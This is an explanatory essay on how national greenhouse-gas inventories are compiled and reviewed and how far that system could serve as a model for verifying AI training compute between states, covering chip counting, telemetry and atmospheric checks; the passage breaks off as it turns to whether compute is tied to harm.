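# Where greenhouse-gas accounting fails as a model for verifying AI development

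## How are national emissions accounted for, and why is this proposed as a model for AI?

Greenhouse-gas accounting means estimating how much carbon dioxide, methane and other heat-trapping gas a country, company or site releases over a given period. National governments do this under two treaties, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each government compiles an inventory, a yearly account of its emissions and its removals (gas taken out of the air, for example by forests and soils), broken down by source and by gas. It sends the inventory to the treaty secretariat, which publishes it and organises a review by outside experts.

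Some writers on artificial intelligence propose a similar system for AI. They reason that governments may come to want rules on the most powerful AI systems, but that no government will restrain its own developers unless it can check that rival countries are doing the same. Checking requires something to count, and they propose counting computing power, or compute, as climate policy counts carbon. Judging the comparison requires knowing how emissions accounting works, including how much of it relies on trust.

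### How a government builds an inventory

Governments calculate most of their emissions and measure few of them directly. The compiler of an inventory takes activity data, meaning how much of something people did in the year (tonnes of coal burned, head of cattle kept), and multiplies it by an emission factor, the emissions per unit of that activity:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Suppose a country's power stations burn 1,000,000 tonnes of coal in a year, and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. (The carbon dioxide weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom joins with two oxygen atoms from the air.) The estimate is then 1,000,000 × 2.4 = 2,400,000 tonnes. The factor of 2.4 is illustrative; real ones vary with the coal's carbon and water content. To make this estimate without measuring emissions at the chimney, the government needs fuel records, which power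 companies already keep for commercial reasons, and a laboratory figure for the carbon dioxide released per tonne of coal.

UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (decision 18/CMA.1, 2018) requires every country to follow the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The guidelines sort methods into tiers. Tier 1 uses default emission factors from the IPCC, while higher tiers require more detailed national data, such as tests of the coal a country burns. Countries should use the recommended tier for their key categories, which are roughly the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent of the total. A country that lacks the resources may use tier 1 instead if it documents why.

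Coal mines also leak methane, and a tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide. To add the two gases, the compiler converts methane into CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide judged to have the same warming effect. The multiplier is methane's global warming potential over 100 years. If the mines in the example leak 5,000 tonnes of methane and the multiplier is 28, the leak counts as 140,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and coal's contribution to the inventory rises to 2,540,000 tonnes. The 100-year horizon is a convention. Methane breaks down within decades, so a shorter horizon would give it a larger multiplier, but the totals are comparable because every country uses the same horizon.

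The compiler repeats this for seven gases across five sectors: energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture, land use and forestry, and waste. The sum is the national total, which governments report both with and without land use and forestry. It excludes fuel for international flights and shipping. A country may also leave out a source that emits less than 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, whichever is lower, as long as all such omissions together stay below 0.1 per cent of that total.

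Governments must quantify the uncertainty in their figures for each source, for the total and for the trend. If the coal factor in the example could be 5 per cent too high or too low, the inventory must disclose that the carbon dioxide figure could be off by 120,000 tonnes. Compilers also cross-check fuel emissions using the reference approach. They work out how much coal, oil and gas the country had available (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks), calculate the carbon dioxide from that, and compare it with the carbon dioxide from the fuel that power stations, factories and vehicles appear to have burned. A large gap points to a mistake or to fuel that was burned but not reported.

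When a compiler corrects an emission factor, the whole series must be recalculated, back to 1990 for most countries. Suppose the country burned 1,500,000 tonnes of coal in 1990 and 1,000,000 tonnes in the latest year, and its laboratory now finds that the true factor is 2.3 rather than 2.4. If the compiler changed only the latest year, emissions would seem to have fallen from 3.6 to 2.3 million tonnes, or 36 per cent. Coal burning fell by 33 per cent, and the other three points would come from the new laboratory result. Using the new factor for every year brings the trend back to 33 per cent.

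Such revisions are routine. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) covers the Annex I countries, the mostly industrialised states that must report yearly under the 1992 Convention. In 2026, 41 of them changed their figures for 1990. Excluding land use, 35 changed their totals by less than 1 per cent, five changed theirs by between 1 and 2 per cent, and the United Kingdom cut its total by 2.28 per cent. Land use is much harder to estimate. When it is included, Finland lowered its 1990 total by 12.95 per cent and Iceland by 12.62 per cent. Under the rules, even changes this large to 36-year-old figures count as improvements in method, not as admissions of false reporting.

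### Who checks it, and what the checkers may say

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit a biennial transparency report, which tracks progress towards the climate target each country has set for itself. The inventory is either part of this report or submitted with it. Outside experts check the report in a technical expert review. The secretariat selects each team from a roster of specialists nominated by governments and some intergovernmental organisations. The experts must first complete a training programme, and they serve in an individual capacity. Two of them lead the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The same team may not review a country twice in a row.

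The review team may work remotely, meet in one place, or travel to the country. It normally visits for a country's first report and for at least two reports in any ten years, though developing countries may choose to have the team meet in one place instead. The country must consent to a visit and agree to its dates. The reviewers send preliminary questions at least four weeks before the review week, draft their report within two months after it, and give the country at least a month to comment. The process should take no more than twelve months, and the secretariat publishes the result.

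Reviewers can make two kinds of finding. They issue a recommendation when a country has not met a requirement worded with "shall", and an encouragement when it has not met a softer one. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) gives examples of both for developing countries, which may claim looser rules ("flexibility") where they lack capacity. Such a country may end its data series three years before submission instead of two, but it receives a recommendation if the series ends four years before. If it uses its flexibility to leave out projections of future emissions altogether, reviewers can only encourage it to supply them.

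The list of things that reviewers may not do is longer. They may not make political judgements or assess whether a country's target, domestic policies or financial support to others are adequate. They may not question a developing country's decision to claim flexibility, or whether it really lacks the capacity. The World Resources Institute (WRI) adds in its guide to the rules that reviewers may not publish anything the country has marked confidential. These limits follow from the decision's wording that the review should be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. In practice, facilitative means that the team helps the country report better next time. Non-intrusive means that the team works from what the country submits and how it answers the team's questions, with no right to arrive unannounced or search for an emissions source the country left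 out. Non-punitive means that a bad review carries no penalty.

The expert review is followed by a stage for governments, called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Any country may send written questions to the country under review, which then gives a presentation at a working-group session and takes further questions there. The secretariat publishes the exchange.

### How many countries take part

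As of 17 November 2026, countries had submitted 140 first transparency reports, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 countries had been through the multilateral stage, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft before negotiators on 22 November at COP31, the annual UN climate conference. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that countries left Antalya without agreeing on a cover decision, the conference's political summary. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, describe a dispute over whether to mention a transition away from fossil fuels, while several narrower decisions were adopted. That dispute gives no reason to doubt the count. A month earlier, the Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced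 Transparency Framework*, a University of Maryland brief, counted 138 reporting countries. It calls the first round a solid start and the reviews constructive, but finds that governments and civil society paid the public stage far less attention than its designers envisioned.

The countries that submitted the first hundred or so reports, by April 2025, were also responsible for about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). But some countries missed the deadline for first reports, which was 31 December 2024. Seventeen months later, on 31 May 2026, 14 mandatory reports were still missing, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026). (The least developed countries and small island states report at their own discretion, and 27 of them had done so.) Among the large emitters, India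 (2026) produced its first report at least a year late.

The United States is the large emitter that has stopped reporting. It is the world's second largest, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes, and it left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, three weeks after President Trump announced that it would also leave the 1992 Convention. By 7 August 2026 the secretariat had received that year's inventories from 42 Annex I parties, including Russia, but not from the United States. CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed its April 2025 publication deadline, for the first time in nearly thirty years. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, then obtained the completed 2025 inventory through a freedom-of-information request and posted it online (EDF, 2026).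 In April 2026 EDF saw no sign that the agency had begun work on the next one.

That month the University of Maryland used the EPA's methods to publish its own inventory of US emissions (E&E News, *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in*). The gap in the official record therefore had a political cause, not a technical one, and the university could largely fill it because the methods were public and it could get the data they required. If a government stopped reporting its AI computing, outsiders would need similarly open methods and records to fill the gap.

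### What there is to count in AI

Compute means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. The smallest unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. The chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. People measure a run by its total number of operations, for instance 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Running the finished model for users also takes compute.

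Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. The H100 is a data-centre chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100s. The conversion puts different chips on one scale, as CO2-equivalent does for different gases.

The compute used in a training run can be estimated in the same way as emissions in an inventory, by multiplying activity data by a factor. The activity data are the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, and the factor is the number of operations each chip performs per second. As an illustration in round figures, suppose that 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, since chips spend much of their time waiting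 for data or for each other. The total is 10,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips.

### What AI verification has to establish

Adding up the operations is the easy part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what else a government would need to know before it could trust a rival's compliance. The authors, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, imagine a "Prover" (a company or state that wants to show it has kept the rules) and a "Verifier" who checks. The Prover first declares which large computing clusters it owns and what it has used them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and a large use is one that occupies such a number for several months. The Verifier then has four things to establish:

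1. The declared uses are accurate. If a company declares that a given training run produced a given model, the run must have happened as described.
2. The declared uses comply with the rules. A developer might honestly declare a model that it trained on prohibited biological data, or that it released without a required approval, and hope that nobody notices.
3. The declared clusters have no undeclared uses. A data centre known to everyone could spend part of its time on a secret training run.
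4. No undeclared clusters exist, either as separate sites or inside known data centres.

The logic is that of a complete list. If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then all large uses comply. It also follows that the scheme is roughly as good as its worst part. Suppose a Verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster. A government bent on cheating will build the hidden cluster, and the detection probability of the scheme as a whole, the chance that it reveals a violation that has occurred, is then about 20 per cent. (Baker and colleagues note a complication: a cheat might commit several small violations of different kinds that add up to a large one. They suggest setting the thresholds lower to allow for it.)

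The emissions review does little of what is on this list. Its experts test whether a report is consistent with the guidelines, which partly covers the first item. On the second, they may consider whether a country is meeting its own target, but they may not judge whether the target is adequate, and there is no common limit to hold the country to. On the third and fourth, the reference approach can reveal fuel that a country burned and did not report, but nobody searches for undeclared power stations. The climate system was not designed to catch a determined cheat, and copying its emissions reporting would cover only part of what Baker and colleagues want.

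The paper also proposes accounting for compute, after considering the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses, so a Verifier who tracked it would have to inspect much that has nothing to do with AI. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a Prover could easily hide them. Chips are specialised, and thousands of them are bulky, so they are the least intrusive thing to track. Verification would go well beyond expert review of a document. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to break it.

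### The case for the precedent

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph argues that AI policy lacks a measurable quantity to regulate, which climate policy found two decades ago. His precedent is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Regulators capped total emissions, issued permits and let companies trade them. At first they issued too many permits, the price collapsed, and critics dismissed the scheme. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 per cent. In his account, AI policy is where climate policy was before the carbon market opened. More than 60 countries have national AI strategies and hundreds of companies have signed voluntary commitments, but the incentives have not changed.

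Compute could be the quantity that AI regulators measure, and Christoph thinks it would serve better than carbon does. Frontier AI now needs chips, data centres and electricity on an industrial scale. He cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, about as much as Japan consumes. Cloud companies already meter, log and bill the use of their chips by the hour. Compute is also a physical quantity that others can verify, whereas regulating what a model can do would require subjective judgements. On that basis he proposes tradable permits for large training runs, weighted by risk, with random audits and rising penalties. The regulator would not watch every run, because it would only have to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

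The argument is stronger than a short article can show. Christoph compares metering compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack, but national inventories mostly multiply a tonnage by an emission factor, and their forest figures depend heavily on modelling. A cloud provider's logs record each chip-hour as it happens, and when one company rents chips from another, both keep records and have opposite interests in the size of the bill. There are also fewer sites to monitor, because a training run of the size in the example above needs thousands of expensive chips working together, whereas emissions come from every car, cow and boiler in a country. If imprecise emissions estimates can support a treaty with nearly 200 members, accurate compute records from a few hundred data centres should be able to support some kind of agreement. The carbon market's bad start also suggests that a scheme can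 be worth having even if it doesn't work well at first.

However, all of this applies only to compute that somebody has already declared. A developer that owns its chips has logs but no bills from an outside provider, and a secret cluster has no customer who could dispute an invoice. Christoph does not claim otherwise, and he grants that "compute is not harm", that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay under a threshold, and that the monitoring could turn into state surveillance of private research. He sees these as design problems of a kind that bank regulators already face.

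Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, takes the treaty as her model instead of the market. Her essay in Pearls and Irritations, *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, praises the 2015 agreement as a living framework of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. An AI version would add common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, compulsory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, and independent tests of systems that could endanger areas such as biological safety or critical infrastructure. But Palacio does not think climate diplomacy is enough, because AI's output is hard to verify and its capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. Where political trust is weak, she writes, the agreement would also need testing, limits and verification from the nuclear non-proliferation regime,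 as well as political bodies able to impose consequences. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful, because Paris requires countries to state targets but not to meet them, and China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions.

### What an emissions-style system relies on

Emissions accounting works as well as it does partly because of its rules and partly because what those rules assume about emissions, and about the governments that report them, is true. Anyone who wants to apply the rules to another subject has to check whether the same assumptions hold there. Five of them matter here.

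Emissions leave traces that outsiders can measure. Coal passes through mines, ports and customs offices before anyone burns it, so the reference approach can compare the inventory with production and trade records. The gases then enter the atmosphere, which anyone can sample. Without these traces, a reader would have to trust the government's figures.

Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a car in Texas, and two tonnes do about twice the damage of one. Inventory compilers can therefore add up emissions from different sources, and treaties can use the total as a measure of harm.

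Governments can publish their emissions data. The secretariat posts the reports online, though a country may merge categories where the detail would expose business or military information. This exception can stay modest because a rival learns little of value from a cement industry's emissions. Publication also let a university step in for the EPA.

Most governments report their emissions more or less honestly. A review based on submitted documents, with visits only by consent and no penalties, can improve a report from a government that is trying to be accurate. If the government were trying to deceive, the same reviewers might correct the format of its tables but miss the fraud.

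Finally, the system can tolerate error and delay. The newest figures in an inventory may be two years old when it is submitted, the review can take another year, and countries are still correcting their figures for 1990. This does little damage because warming depends on emissions accumulated over decades, and late corrections are still useful.

Some differences between AI and emissions reporting could disappear with time and money. AI has no counterpart to the IPCC's guidelines, no trained roster of reviewers and no thirty-year series of data, but emissions reporting once had none of these either. Time and money may also supply some of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe. A structural disanalogy is a difference that would remain even if AI reporting had decades of money and method behind it. For example, the difference would be structural if counting operations more precisely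 still did not show how dangerous a model is. The following sections assess, for each of the five conditions, whether AI fails to meet it, whether that failure is structural, and how far emissions reporting meets it.

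## Does AI development leave physical traces that outsiders can measure?

Outsiders can check a country's emissions figures against data on its fuel supply and measurements of the atmosphere, though both checks have gaps, some of them large. AI computing has a partial equivalent of the fuel check but nothing like the atmospheric one.

### Balancing the carbon

The reference approach, the cross-check on fuel supply that inventory compilers run, relies on the conservation of mass. In slides for a meeting with the International Energy Agency, the IPCC (2020) explains that carbon entering an economy as fuel either reaches the air or goes somewhere else that the compiler can identify, such as a stockpile, a chemical product or unburned ash. For each fuel, the calculation is:

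emissions = (apparent consumption − excluded carbon) × fraction oxidised × 44/12

Apparent consumption is the carbon, in tonnes, in the fuel available to the country, leaving out fuel for international ships and aircraft. Excluded carbon is the carbon in fuel that industry used as a raw material instead of burning. The fraction oxidised is 1 unless some carbon stays in ash or soot. The last term converts tonnes of carbon into tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is 12/44 carbon by weight.

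If a country mines 600,000 tonnes of coal, imports 700,000, exports 200,000 and adds 100,000 to its stockpiles, it has 1,000,000 tonnes left to burn. At 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, burning it would emit 2,400,000 tonnes. But if the country's power stations and factories report burning only 900,000 tonnes, the sectoral approach, which adds up emissions user by user, gives 2,160,000 tonnes, 10 per cent less. The climate secretariat would notice this difference, because its initial assessment of an inventory looks for differences of more than 5 per cent for any type of fuel. UNFCCC (2025) lists this test among the secretariat's standard checks. The stock figures might be wrong, or a factory might be missing from the accounts.

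The government under review supplies much of the data for this check, but it cannot freely invent its imports and exports because its trading partners keep their own customs records. It also helps that, according to the IPCC's slides, the carbon dioxide from a tonne of fuel depends on the fuel's carbon content and hardly at all on the technology that burns it.

Methane emissions depend on technology and maintenance. Outsiders can't calculate from fuel statistics how much gas escaped through a faulty valve, so they have to measure methane in the air.

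### Working back from the air to the source

Atmospheric inversion starts from the measured concentration of a gas and infers the emissions that most likely produced it. The Salata Institute's *New tool lets anyone audit a country’s methane claims* (2026) describes an open-access version developed at Harvard, the Integrated Methane Inversion. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers place a country's reported emissions on a map and add sources that the report leaves out, such as wetlands.
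2. They run a model of the atmosphere, driven by weather records, to calculate the methane concentrations that satellites should have measured if the map were right.
3. They compare these with the concentrations that the satellites did measure.
4. They adjust the emissions on the map until they find the best fit to both the measurements and the original report, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

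Suppose an inventory lists a gas field's leaks as 100,000 tonnes a year, give or take 50,000. According to a wind model, leaks of that size should raise the concentration downwind by 20 parts per billion. A satellite measures a rise of 30, give or take 10, which alone would imply leaks of 150,000 tonnes, give or take 50,000. Since the two estimates are equally uncertain, the best combined estimate is their average, 125,000 tonnes.

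For a single source like this, the best estimate is the value of x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J(x) = (x − r)² / s² + γ (y − Kx)² / e²

Here r is the reported figure and s is its uncertainty, y is the measured rise in concentration and e is its uncertainty, and K is the rise that each tonne should cause. The first term penalises departures from the report, and the second penalises departures from the measurement. The weight γ is 1 in the example. In *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends*, Estrada, Jacob and colleagues (2026) set γ at 0.1 or 0.2, because nearby satellite readings tend to share the same errors and so should count for less than the same number of independent readings. They also solve for 2,600 values at once, most of them emissions from small areas of the map.

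Their study covers the contiguous United States from 2019 to 2024. They used the EPA's inventory as the starting map and between 7.6 and 10.4 million readings a year, mainly from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite. They ran the inversion 42 times with different assumptions about the errors, and report the average, lowest and highest results. The table gives the main figures in millions of tonnes of methane a year.

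| Source | EPA inventory, 2017–2020 | Inversion, 2019–2024 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| All human sources | 27.7 | 37.2 (31.7–44.7) |
| Oil and gas | 7.6 | 12.5 (10.3–15.0) |
| Livestock | 9.4 | 12.1 (10.9–14.4) |
| Landfills | 4.4 | 5.7 (4.9–7.1) |
| Coal | 2.2 | 2.6 (2.3–3.0) |
| Rice | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.5–0.6) |

The total from the inversion is 34 per cent above the inventory, and even the lowest of the 42 results is higher than the official figure. The EPA leaves out hydroelectric reservoirs, so the researchers added 2 million tonnes for them to the inventory total. Without reservoirs on either side, the gap would be about 38 per cent. The two totals also cover different years, but a newer inventory that follows the EPA's approach and covers 2019 to 2024 comes to 27.2 million tonnes, so timing does not explain the gap. The researchers also tested their result against readings from ground stations,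 towers and aircraft that they had not used in the inversion. The corrected emissions matched these readings better than the EPA's did, explaining 74 per cent of the variation instead of 61 per cent.

The trends also differ. The newer inventory shows emissions falling by 1.8 per cent a year, with an error of 0.3 percentage points, while the inversion shows no change, with an error of 1 point. Part of the official decline is in landfill emissions, and Estrada and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this part to a change in the model used to estimate those emissions. For a treaty to cut emissions, an apparent cut caused by a change of model is a more serious problem than a total that is too low every year.

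The Harvard group has also applied the method to 161 countries. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025) puts human methane emissions in 2023 at 375 million tonnes, 15 per cent above the 326 million in official reports. The range is 299 to 392 million, so the global total could be consistent with the reports. But in 44 countries the estimate exceeds the report by more than 50 per cent, and in about as many others it is at least 23 per cent lower. Estimated emissions from China's coal mines are 14.0 million tonnes, compared with an official figure of 21.2 million. A government has no obvious reason to exaggerate its coal emissions, so crude emission factors probably explain more of these gaps than dishonesty does.

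### Where the atmospheric check is weak

Inversion works badly for small sources. Researchers score each result from 0, if it depends only on the starting map, to 1, if it depends only on the measurements. The gas field in the example would score 0.5. In the American study, California scores 0.72 and Rhode Island, the smallest state, scores 0.07. Rhode Island's emissions are too weak to separate from its neighbours', so its result mostly repeats the EPA's figure. Small countries have the same problem.

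Satellites also need clear skies. Indonesia is the world's second largest coal producer and reports low methane emissions from its mines, but the Harvard group had too few readings there to correct the figure. Satellites also measure total methane, whatever its source. Where oil wells stand among wetlands, as in Canada and Nigeria, researchers have to divide the total between them largely by using the shares in the emissions map they started with.

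Carbon dioxide is harder still, because plants and soils absorb and release huge quantities of it. To identify the carbon dioxide that comes from fossil fuels, researchers must also measure other chemicals or isotopes. When the IPCC (2022) brought together inventory compilers and atmospheric scientists, the group on fuel combustion knew of no country that had improved its carbon dioxide inventory with atmospheric measurements. The land-use group heard of inversions indicating that New Zealand's coastal areas and Australia's rangelands were absorbing carbon, but the inventories recorded no absorption there. Researchers had not yet explained the discrepancy. In another case, an inversion suggested that California was underestimating emissions from its dairies, but measurements from vehicles and aircraft confirmed the inventory's emission factors and showed that the inversion was wrong.

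The experts therefore regarded a mismatch as a reason to investigate both the atmospheric estimate and the inventory, and this sometimes improves the inventory. Atmospheric data showed pulses of nitrous oxide from American soils as they froze and thawed, and the United States improved its reporting as a result. Atmospheric checks work better for industrial gases with few or no natural sources. Some countries use atmospheric estimates of fluorinated gases in their inventories, and air samples revealed new emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas. But outsiders depend mainly on the fuel balance to check carbon dioxide from fuel, and they have no comparably strong check for forests and soils.

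### What an outsider can see of a data centre

Large AI sites are easy to notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives this as one reason to base verification on computing. Satellite images show the buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment. The power company knows how much electricity each site uses, and customs officers may have records of the chips.

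A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s some 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. The company that supplies the power would necessarily know about a site of that size, which would also be difficult to hide from satellites.

An outsider who knows a site's power draw and chip type can calculate a ceiling on its computing. If 45 megawatts supports 32,000 H100s, and each can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, the site cannot have performed more than about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. But the ceiling does not show what the operations were for. The same electricity use would be consistent with one training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten runs a tenth of that size, a chatbot with millions of users, or a weather model. A steady load may suggest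 training, and a load that rises and falls each day may suggest customer use, but an operator can run both at one site and keep the total load steady.

Physical traces also leave the purpose of training unclear. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The UN board discusses tamper-detecting devices inside the building that record the energy use of individual chips and the traffic between them. The traffic data would help distinguish training from running a finished model, because training requires much faster communication between chips. But the devices could not show what the chips were computing.

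Even the ceiling is less certain than its counterpart in emissions accounting, because the number of operations per kilowatt-hour changes with each generation of chips, while the carbon in a given kind of coal is fixed by chemistry. If the chips in the example were twice as efficient as the outsider believed, the true ceiling would be 5 × 10^26 operations. In this respect, computing is more like methane, whose emissions depend on the equipment, than carbon dioxide.

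### No common atmosphere

Unreported methane still raises the concentration in the air, so researchers may detect it through atmospheric inversion. An undeclared training run doesn't add to a comparable total that outsiders can measure. It uses electricity, but the 90-day run in the example would use about 0.1 terawatt-hours, or 0.02 per cent of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres worldwide used in 2024, which is too little to detect as a discrepancy in global electricity figures.

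A training run produces a file. Shavit notes that once a developer has trained a prohibited model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Finding a copy would prove that somebody had trained the model, but not necessarily where or when. If the developer did not share the model, outsiders would have no copy to find.

A verifier could try to imitate the reference approach by comparing a country's computing capacity with its declared uses. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents. Running all year at 40 per cent of top speed, they would perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations. If the country's companies declare uses totalling 10^27, the missing 2.6 × 10^26 would be enough for two secret runs of 10^26 FLOP. But the verifier would find the same gap if nobody had cheated and the chips had averaged 32 per cent of top speed instead of 40. An inspector could resolve the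 same question about coal by measuring the unburned stockpile, but unused computing time leaves nothing behind to measure.

Verifiers can therefore draw up a balance for chips, as they can for fuel, but not for the operations the chips perform. To learn what those operations were, they need a record made while the chips were running.

### Traces that someone has to create

Shavit's 2023 design is an early plan for making such records. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model held in the chip's memory. Training constantly changes the model's internal numbers, or weights, so a snapshot identifies the run the chip was working on. The developer would also have to keep a transcript of each run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

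An inspector would then pick chips at random, read their snapshots and ask for the matching transcripts. The two sides would check together that training as the transcript describes would have produced the snapshot, while keeping the model and data confidential. A snapshot without a valid transcript would be evidence of a hidden run.

Random sampling makes inspection practical. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret run. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them took part is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run, as long as the chips involved saved a snapshot during it and nobody has tampered with the snapshots. The inspector can only sample chips on the list, so Shavit's design also tracks chips through the supply chain.

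Shavit acknowledged large gaps in the plan. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to locate them. The plan did not cover small training runs, and parts of it depended on unsolved technical problems. Experts still disagree about how soon, or whether, hardware could verify compliance between rival states. The UN board reports views ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

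Telemetry, the readings that chips already produce about themselves, could be available sooner. Nvidia's chips report their temperature, clock speed, power draw, memory use and data transfers through a standard software library. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses such readings, collected once a second, to separate training from other work without access to the model or its data. When operators acted in good faith, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time across different types of hardware.

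That is impressive, but an inspector would still get many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 computing jobs are declared as something other than training, but 10 of them are training runs. If the classifier has the same error rate on both kinds of job, it will catch nearly all of the 10 and also flag about 18 harmless jobs, so only about a third of its alarms will be real. Inspectors could follow up 28 alarms, but deliberate deception is a harder problem. The readings come from software that the operator controls, and at present a verifier cannot tell whether they are genuine, altered or replayed from an earlier job. Engineers could build a protected channel for the readings, or place probes near the chips to pick up their electromagnetic emissions. The probes would be harder to fool, but their recordings might reveal the model's design.

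Publicly funded computing centres would be a sensible place to develop these methods. To build classifiers, researchers need recordings from large jobs of a known type, and private AI companies have little reason to release such recordings. Switzerland's Alps cluster has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and researchers used it to develop Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. Telemetry from such a machine would give researchers a shared set of examples for testing their methods. It would not show what a distrusted government was doing, since that government could decline to take part.

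### Counting the chips instead

The stock of chips is much better suited to accounting than their use. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board, so a count could begin at a few factories. Unlike a tonne of coal, a chip can carry its own serial number and is not consumed by use, so an inspector can return a year later and check that it is still there. Much as in the fuel balance, the current stock would be last year's stock plus chips made and imported, minus those exported or scrapped. If the main producing countries cooperated, this count could be more accurate than many of the activity data in emissions inventories.

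Chips are harder to track than coal in one respect, because a data centre needs them only once, while a power station needs a constant supply of fuel and each delivery is another chance to notice it. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 32,000 chips in the example would weigh some 500 tonnes with their servers. A country that burns a million tonnes of coal a year gets through that much in five hours, so chip smugglers have far less to move. The UN board also warns that developers can rent computing capacity in another country, which even an accurate count of the chips at home would miss. The count would be least reliable for a government with its own chip factories, because outsiders would have to accept its production figures or gain access to the plants.

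These are serious problems, but customs services, arms inspectors and inventory compilers all deal with versions of them, and more money and better records would help. So for outsiders, measuring the stock of chips is mostly comparable to measuring emissions. Measuring how the chips are used is different, and investment alone cannot remove that difference. Decades of investment could produce a trustworthy recorder for every chip, but someone would still have to install it and let the inspector read it. A foreign university can check a country's methane emissions with public satellite data without asking its government, whereas measuring AI training requires prior consent from the operator or the state that controls the operator.

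## Is compute tied to harm as carbon dioxide is tied to warming?

Physics ties carbon dioxide emissions closely to warming, but compute is tied much more loosely to the harm governments fear from some AI systems. Even if every operator consented and inspectors could count a country's AI operations exactly, governments would know how much computing had taken place but much less about what the resulting systems could do.

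### What a tonne of carbon dioxide does

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global surface temperature by 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C:

warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45 °C × cumulative emissions ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2019, which by this formula caused about 1.1 °C of warming. Other gases add to this, and airborne particles offset part of it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming from all sources at 1.37 °C in 2025. By the same formula, limiting further warming from carbon dioxide to 0.3 °C would allow about another 670 billion tonnes of emissions, or 480 to 1,110 billion across the formula's range. That range is wide, but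 the uncertainty applies equally to every country's tonnes.

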